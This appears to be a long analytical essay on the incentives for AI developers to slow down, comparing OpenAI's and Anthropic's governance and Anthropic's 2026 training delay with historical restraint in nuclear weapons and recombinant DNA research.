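In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with the directors and that they had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, campaigned for his return, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. Five days later he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Because the board's complaint was about candor, this was not a clear contest between safety and profit. But the board's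 legal power to dismiss him was of little use when the staff were ready to follow him to Microsoft.

In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns, so investors' possible profits are no longer limited. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the directors and received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. It therefore has a large financial interest in the company it oversees. On safety and security, however, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. That rule is stricter than the usual one for public benefit corporations, but it has not yet faced a public test like the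 one in 2023.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly but could replace directors who refused to do so. On most other shareholder matters, the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes, so public investors cannot outvote them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Once most of the founders have gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against hostile takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

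One weakness of this design, according to Mowshowitz, is that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. It can therefore restrain the founders only if the employees don't side with them, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with Altman. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general rather than for AI safety.

The design protects Anthropic from shareholders' votes, but OpenAI reinstated Altman without a shareholder vote. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they also supply much of its computing power. A falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of its employees' shares, whoever controlled the board.

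The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September, worth some $26 billion at the closing price on 30 November. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge greatly reduces their potential personal gain, but people who plan to give a fortune away may still want it to be as large as possible.

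### What Anthropic told investors about delay

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic treated safety partly as a cost. It warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also told investors that its public-benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. In the September draft, Anthropic had described safety work as "resource-intensive" and competing with computing and staff for limited funds, as Wang and Soni reported. It called the returns on this work unclear but also said that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI.

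These warnings don't show how much a delay costs. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News that such long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A warning that safety measures could slow the company down doesn't show that they have slowed it much. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work.

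Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed pretraining its next model by more than a month, to protect the model against theft. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, complains that the company presented the delay to investors as a risk in October and to the public as safety leadership on 30 November. Both descriptions can be true, since restraint that protects the public will often cost shareholders money. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Its stronger objection is that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so outsiders cannot check how long the delay was or what it cost.

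### Commercial reasons for caution

Safety can also be good for business. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei has argued that companies want models they can easily control and understand. A bank, for example, won't keep paying for an agent that deletes its records. But customers have much more reason to pay for protection from failures that would hurt them than for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to design a weapon. Those safeguards can also inconvenience honest users.

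A safety policy can create its own commercial incentive. In 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy in which it promised not to release certain models until it had suitable safeguards. According to TIME's 2025 article *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company argued that this gave it a financial reason to finish the safeguards on time. The incentive works only while the company keeps the promise, and TIME noted that Anthropic judged its own compliance and could change the policy at will.

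Companies also have reputations to protect, but when a careless company causes an incident, its competitors can bear some of the damage. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any developer could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Because a careful company can suffer for a rival's mistake, it has a reason to want rules for everyone.

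Recruitment also rewards caution, as Amodei describes in his account of the Race to the Top. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the need to keep staff loyal pressures Anthropic to appear to follow its values, not necessarily to follow them. Employees are harder to fool than customers because they know more about the company's conduct. But in a company that has just gone public, many employees have also become richer through its growth.

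Insurers could reward caution by charging reckless companies more. This may work for ordinary accidents, but Anthropic's prospectus warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover for catastrophes. An insurer also has no reason to charge for damage beyond the value of its assets, because it could never pay for that damage.

A slowdown that bound every developer might even improve their finances. Each could sell its existing models for longer and spend less on training new ones, without losing customers to a rival's newer model. The savings could be large, since Anthropic spent more on computing in 2025 than it earned. But that spending covered running models for customers as well as training them, and a slowdown would mainly reduce training. Anthropic would also still have to pay for the computing it has promised to buy, although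 it could use some of it to serve more customers.

Shareholders might be unhappy even if profits rose. In late November investors valued Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the previous year, which one investment manager said "assumes years of rapid growth". A company that earned more now but grew more slowly could be worth less. The argument is more convincing about a developer's cash flow than about its share price. It fails if foreign or smaller rivals can keep improving their models and take the developer's customers.

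### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the delay would last at least six weeks. They were up 7.83% at one point during the day, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-Aktie steigt* (2026), and closed up 15.9% at $106.45, adding about $190 billion to the company's market value. Tech Trenches concluded that investors did not see the six weeks as a cost.

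That conclusion goes too far, because several other things happening at the same time could each have raised the price enough to hide a loss from the delay. MSCI, which compiles widely used stock indexes, was adding Anthropic at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions reports of an upcoming encryption announcement and speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations.

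Investors also already knew about much of the delay, because the prospectus had disclosed it five weeks earlier. The essay did contain new information, including Amodei's proposal for a law that would slow every frontier developer. Investors might have welcomed the proposal because such a law would hold back Anthropic's rivals or make a disaster less likely, or they might have ignored it.

The shares were volatile anyway. They fell to $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $91.88 two days later, a rise of 24% before Amodei published anything. If the delay had reduced Anthropic's value by 2%, or about $25 billion, nobody could have detected the loss among swings of that size.

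## Nuclear weapons: fear of a rival, and later limits

Many of the physicists who first saw how to make an atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany would build one before anyone else. A few of them tried to slow the research before they helped speed it up. Commercial pressure explains little about the bomb's development, since governments paid for it and nobody expected to sell one.

### Keeping fission secret

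Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, those two could break up two more atoms, and so on, producing enormous energy. He feared from the start that the reaction could be used to make a bomb. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). Britain's leading physicists thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he was then considering.

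In January 1939 Szilard learned in New York that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Nobody yet knew whether each split released enough new neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought it unlikely. When Szilard asked him to keep fission work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

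On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that a cable about secrecy might follow. When weeks passed without a cable, the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and it published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers.

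At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a better plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr cooperated despite his doubts.

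Joliot-Curie refused. Like Bohr and Fermi, he thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible, because the only design anyone had considered needed tons of natural uranium. Holding back could deprive his team of credit for its discoveries, and therefore of money to develop nuclear power. He believed in open science, and he expected copies of unpublished papers to reach Germany anyway. Secrecy also seemed too late because an American news agency had reported, wrongly, that a group in Washington had announced the French result.

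He also doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, which is the problem of trust in a stag hunt. As far as the French knew, only two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group were promoting it. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Despite a plan to keep the idea from Germany, German physicists wrote to their ministries about it. Scientists in Britain, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, also alerted their governments, and official research began.

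In 1940, physicists in the United States had a second chance to keep their work secret. The government would not impose secrecy, and an admiral suggested that they censor themselves. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper, but Columbia's George Pegram eventually persuaded him not to publish the result. German scientists later got the carbon measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

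In June two Berkeley physicists published a description of the first step towards making plutonium, without seeing its connection to bombs. Other scientists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors, proposing that a committee read every fission paper before publication. He promised authors that their withheld papers would eventually appear with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, eighteen months before the United States entered the war.

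Since Joliot-Curie's refusal, far more scientists had come to take the danger seriously, because France was falling to the German army. Requests for secrecy now came from a committee respected in the profession instead of through private telegrams, and a few journal editors could enforce its decisions. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried fission research, and warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

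The censorship was a real case of voluntary restraint, but it applied only to publication. The physicists continued their research, and secrecy helped their own side in the race.

### A race against a rival that had stopped

By the summer of 1939 Szilard wanted a government project. He drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German research and urged an American effort, according to *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. In Britain in March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. They argued that if Germany had such a weapon, the best defence would be to threaten retaliation with a similar one.

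The Allies knew that German scientists had discovered fission and that Germany controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. If the Allies held back and Germany did not, Hitler could defeat them. Few reasons to race could be stronger. But in 1942, as the American project was becoming a vast industrial effort, German officials decided not to attempt a bomb on that scale, and the Allies did not find out for more than two years.

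In late November 1944 an American intelligence unit, the Alsos mission, captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Work did not slow down at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists were designing the American bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team there, left in December after learning that Germany had given up. No other scientist is known to have left the project for that reason. In a 1985 essay, four decades later, Rotblat recalled asking his colleagues why they stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

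The project began from fear of a German victory. Stopping would no longer have risked that, but there were enough other reasons to continue. The war with Japan was killing thousands of people a week. The government had spent most of $2 billion, and officials would have had nothing to show for it if they stopped. Some of them also expected the bomb to strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union.

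In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck and including Szilard, made a different case for restraint. The Franck Report argued that the United States could keep its monopoly for only a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. It proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, but did not ask the government to stop building the bomb. A panel of four senior scientists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, replied that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

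### The Baruch Plan

The first serious attempt to control the bomb came in 1946. A group advising the State Department, with Oppenheimer as its main scientist, doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear programmes, because a country with its own uranium plants could too easily switch them to making bombs. The group therefore proposed an international authority that would own or run every dangerous stage of the work, from mining onwards. Any country that mined uranium for itself would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

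Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy every existing one within three months, then work out controls.

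Each plan put the other side at risk first. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreigners and give up its own project while the United States still had the only bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. Even then, the Americans would still have known how to make more.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could not go ahead. Better terms might not have saved it, because neither government was behaving as if it expected an agreement. Stalin already had a crash programme, helped by spies at Los Alamos, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks.

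### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many American officials had expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy by fusing light atoms and has no natural upper limit on its power. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, led by Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme.

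The eight members who met in October all opposed developing the weapon, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years. Six of them wrote that the United States should never build it, since it might become a weapon of genocide, and hoped that American restraint would set an example. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil "in any light" but proposed conditional restraint, in which the United States would invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. Any country that broke the pledge would need to conduct a large test, which others could probably detect, and the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

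President Truman's other advisers feared the political and military effects if the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb and the United States did not. On 31 January 1950 three of them met him for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build one, they said yes, and he decided to go ahead with the American bomb. The first American test, in November 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller design that used some fusion, and in 1955 it tested a true hydrogen bomb.

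Historians disagree about whether this was a missed opportunity. Herbert York, a weapons physicist who later wrote *The Advisors*, argued that waiting would have carried little risk because, even if the Soviet Union had gone ahead, American atomic bombs would have deterred it while the United States caught up. But David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* shows that Soviet physicists were working on hydrogen bomb designs by 1948. Andrei Sakharov, one of those physicists, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

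Sakharov's testimony is strong evidence that American restraint alone would not have stopped Soviet research. It is weaker evidence against the plan by Fermi and Rabi, which relied on detecting tests rather than on Stalin's goodwill. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime science, urged the government to postpone its first hydrogen bomb test and seek an agreement that neither side would test. The government went ahead with the test, so we don't know how the Soviet Union would have responded to such a proposal.

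Oppenheimer discussed this dispute in 1954, at a hearing on his security clearance. He said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with it only afterwards, as they had with the atomic bomb. He was explaining why his committee might have written a different report in 1949 if it had known about the much better design that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found in 1951. The remark suggests that even the committee's moral objections depended partly on the hydrogen bomb looking clumsy and uncertain at the time.

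### Limits that both sides could check

The nuclear powers had more success when they limited things they could observe. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. The main obstacle to a ban was underground testing, because instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. In March 1962 President Kennedy described a "basic difference" between the American demand for on-site inspections and the Soviet refusal to allow them, according to Realtime 1960s' *Highlights from President Kennedy's Press Conference*. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three at most.

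The negotiators then left underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect violations from a distance by radioactive debris, sound waves or satellite sensors, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It was also easy to obey, since both countries could go on developing weapons by testing underground. About three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history were underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. France and China did not sign it and continued to test in the atmosphere for years.

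The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to new states. Many governments considered building a bomb mainly because a neighbour might. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear materials. The inspectors check whether enough material for a bomb is missing, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A government that trusts these inspections has less reason to fear that its neighbour is building a bomb, and so less reason to build one first.

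Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. For countries such as West Germany and Japan, American protection, which came from separate alliances, was at least as important. The United States could also threaten to withdraw that protection, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear weapons programmes.

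The treaty has had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea left the treaty before testing a bomb in 2006. Even so, the number of nuclear states is much smaller than Kennedy feared. In a debate in October 1960, he spoke of "10, 15, or 20 nations" having a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2003). *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes his later estimates, from March 1963.

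| Date | Kennedy's warning | Actual number of nuclear states |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 10 to 20 | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6, counting Israel |
| 1975 | 15 to 20 | 7, counting Israel and India, which had tested one device |
| 2026 | None | 9 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect. Kennedy was warning about what might happen, and a "nuclear capacity" could mean the ability to build a bomb rather than possession of one. Some countries would have gone without nuclear weapons even without the treaty, because of the expense or because they had a powerful ally. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them as its political system and security changed. But dozens of countries now have the wealth and skill to build nuclear weapons, so difficulty alone cannot explain why only nine have them.

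The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their own arsenals in 1972. Their first agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides added more. Later treaties added on-site inspections and deep cuts. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026).

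The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and 12,187 in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Most of the decline followed the end of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow wanted smaller arsenals with or without treaties. The treaties made the cuts predictable and let each side check that the other was making them.

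### Arms control at the end of 2026

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine kept them from resuming properly. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for the time being. Donald Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), but Lewis (2026) writes in *The 700 Club* that Washington never formally answered. Russia says it will stay within the limits as long as the United States does, though no treaty now requires either country to do so.

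On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, as the Arms Control Association noted in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also gave no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

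The main difficulty is that the three arsenals are so unequal. China has about 620 warheads, the United States had 3,748 in 2023, and Russia has about 4,600 by an American military estimate. China may pass 1,000 by 2030. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* predicts that China will stay out of talks until it matches the roughly 1,780 warheads that the United States and Russia each keep ready, perhaps around 2035. But before the summit Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, a small change that suggests it might join sooner.

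Lewis suggests starting with missiles and bombers, where the numbers are closer. By the latest figures he gives, the United States has 659 deployed, Russia 540 and China about 492, so all three could promise to stay below 700 without dismantling anything. They could count most of each other's missiles and bombers by satellite, without inspectors. Warheads are harder to count, and Lewis admits his limit would not stop China from adding more. He hopes only to gain time for talks.

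The United States and Russia still operate risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, including advance notice of missile launches, according to ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). But SIPRI expects the long fall in the number of warheads to reverse, as countries dismantle old ones more slowly and deploy new ones faster. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row.

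### What carries over to AI

The race against Germany shows that a project can outlast its justification. Few people at Los Alamos changed their plans when evidence arrived that Germany was not close to building a bomb. AI developers have real rivals, which release products, but outsiders see little of what any company has not released. A developer that cites a rival's progress should be able to say what evidence would change its plans, and should then look for that evidence.

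An agreement to slow AI would have to settle the same questions that were disputed in the Baruch Plan, namely who stops first and what the leader may keep. A company or country that is ahead will want verification before it gives anything up, while one that is behind will suspect that the agreement is meant to preserve the leader's advantage. China makes a similar complaint about nuclear talks today.

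There are fewer frontier AI developers than nuclear states, which gives some grounds for hope. But the developers are private companies that can lose sales by holding back, while a government that gives up a bomb loses none. Under the nuclear bargain, governments could also offer civilian reactors to countries that gave up weapons, because inspectors can usually tell reactor fuel from bomb material. With AI, the model that people fear may be the same one that finds new medicines. Breit could protect a physicist's credit for a withheld paper by recording its date, but a similar record would not restore the customers an AI company lost during a delay.

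Nuclear controls depend above all on scarce material. A country needs large, specialised plants to produce enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb, and a thief who steals the design still has to find the material. Allen and Chan contrasted this in 2017 with computer weapons, where someone who steals the code has stolen the weapon. A trained AI model is also a file that people can copy. Training a frontier model still takes a great many advanced chips, so chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but they have many ordinary uses and inspecting them does not show what they are computing.

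AI development produces nothing as visible as a nuclear explosion. A training run in a commercial data centre creates no seismic signal or fallout, and from outside it can look much like the computing that serves customers. The closest nuclear comparison is underground testing, which negotiators left out of the 1963 test ban treaty because they could not agree on inspections.

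## Biological research: moratoria that held and a treaty that was broken

Dangerous biological research, unlike bomb-making, may need only a small laboratory and ordinary equipment. Restraint in this field has depended more on whether researchers were willing to stop than on inspection.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and *E. coli* commonly lives in the human gut. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg in alarm. Berg dismissed the worry at first but gave up the experiment a few months later (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

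Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, soon found an easier way to make recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. By 1973 they could insert foreign genes into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own.

In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Berg, Cohen and Boyer, asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), covered work that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and work that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The scientists acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. They proposed an international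 meeting early the next year to decide how to proceed.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that everyone observed the pause. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret breach is hard to rule out. But scientists had little to gain from one, because they earn credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. The pause was also short and did not restrict most biological research.

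Some scientists still thought the pause was unnecessary. Niels Jerne, who directed an immunology institute in Basel, said his laboratory's plan to put human antibody genes into bacteria would be "entirely harmless". James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but opposed the pause by the time of the meeting.

### From a pause to rules

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most agreed that research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described four levels, each of which added to the one before:

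| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves, negative air pressure, microbes that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, microbes that have passed rigorous tests of containment |

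Scientists at the meeting realised they could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They expected this to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", and it gave them a way to carry on working. They continued to put off a few experiments, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For others, they also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

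The NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research in the United States and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* also attributes compliance to scientists' sense of professional duty and their experience of taking guidance from NIH committees. The threat to funding helps explain why scientists followed the guidelines, but not why they paused research two years earlier, when the NIH had no such rules to enforce. Berg recalls that they wanted the research to go ahead and didn't want to leave others to set the rules, which gave them another reason to cooperate in the meantime.

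The NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years, as experience suggested the danger was minimal. By 2004, according to Berg, scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without documented harm to public health. The pause therefore shows that a scientific field can stop, but not that stopping prevented a disaster. It still seems a reasonable precaution, because nobody had good evidence about the risk in 1974 and the pause lasted only seven months.

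### Money and missing subjects

Commercial interests appeared before the pause ended. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the letter, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks. In April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to make drugs such as insulin using bacteria.

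The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Such companies followed them voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025). But competition put pressure even on university scientists who had to obey them. In the race to clone the insulin gene, a UCSF team broke the rules by using a plasmid the NIH had not yet approved. If biotechnology companies had existed in 1974, Berg would have had to persuade their investors as well as his colleagues.

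Critics also object to what the Asilomar meeting left out. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by ruling out any discussion of biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. The organisers considered inviting the biologist Ethan Signer, who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but they did not invite him. People outside science who might have to live with the risks had almost no say.

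Berg's defence is that these other dangers were still far off, while scientists needed to know whether the experiments they were already planning were safe. The narrow agenda surely made agreement easier, since a meeting of less than four days could hardly have settled the ethics of altering human beings. His defence is weaker on weapons, because the Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to develop weapons from genetically altered microbes. One working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against the military use of such microbes, but the organisers left this out of the final statement. A call from Asilomar probably wouldn't have stopped the Soviet programme, because the Soviet government was already breaking a treaty it had signed against biological weapons.

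### A treaty without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The American programme's plants could produce 650 tons of disease-causing agents a month, according to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999). But the United States kept its nuclear weapons, so it could still deter an attack.

Nixon's decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed in 1972. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no system for checking that members comply.

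The Soviet Union expanded its programme at almost the same time. In 1971 a secret order created Biopreparat, which hid weapons research behind civilian biotechnology, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Davis estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height and had 52 sites, and that little more than 15% of the work there was civilian. Another 15,000 people probably worked at the military's own facilities.

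The reasons are uncertain because the official records are still secret. Zilinskas relies heavily on former Biopreparat scientists, who had no access to the highest-level decisions. In his reconstruction, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted to modernise Soviet biology and used its military potential to win support, while General Yefim Smirnov wanted to save a weapons programme that some other officers considered useless. Both men stood to gain if the government believed the Americans were still developing biological weapons.

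Many Soviet officials believed, or at least told scientists, that the United States had secretly moved its biological weapons programme into companies and universities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the United States ran a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely suggested it had a hidden programme, which made the story more plausible. The United States had in fact stopped, but the Soviet Union had no reliable way to confirm this, and people who wanted to build weapons could exploit the doubt.

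Western governments were too trusting after the treaty. They closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and lost many of the people who understood biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The West learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the treaty, though Russian officials later denied it.

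Imperiale and Casadevall take a more favourable view of the treaty, which had 188 members in 2025. They point out that no state is documented to have attacked another with a biological weapon in the treaty's first 50 years. The ban may have helped by making such weapons shameful. But governments also had other reasons not to use them. Diseases are hard to control, and the victim might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

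From 1995 to 2001, members of the treaty tried to negotiate a protocol that would let them check one another's compliance. By July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries involved supported the chairman's draft as the basis for a final decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose defence research and companies' trade secrets. The talks ended in August without even an agreed report, as Rissanen (2001) describes in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*.

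The United States received most of the blame, but some other governments were insisting on terms that would have weakened the treaty, so the talks might have failed anyway. The American objection also had merit, because a weapons plant can grow microbes in the same kind of tank as a vaccine factory. Inspectors who see enough to tell the two apart may also learn how a company makes its vaccine.

### Making viruses spread more easily

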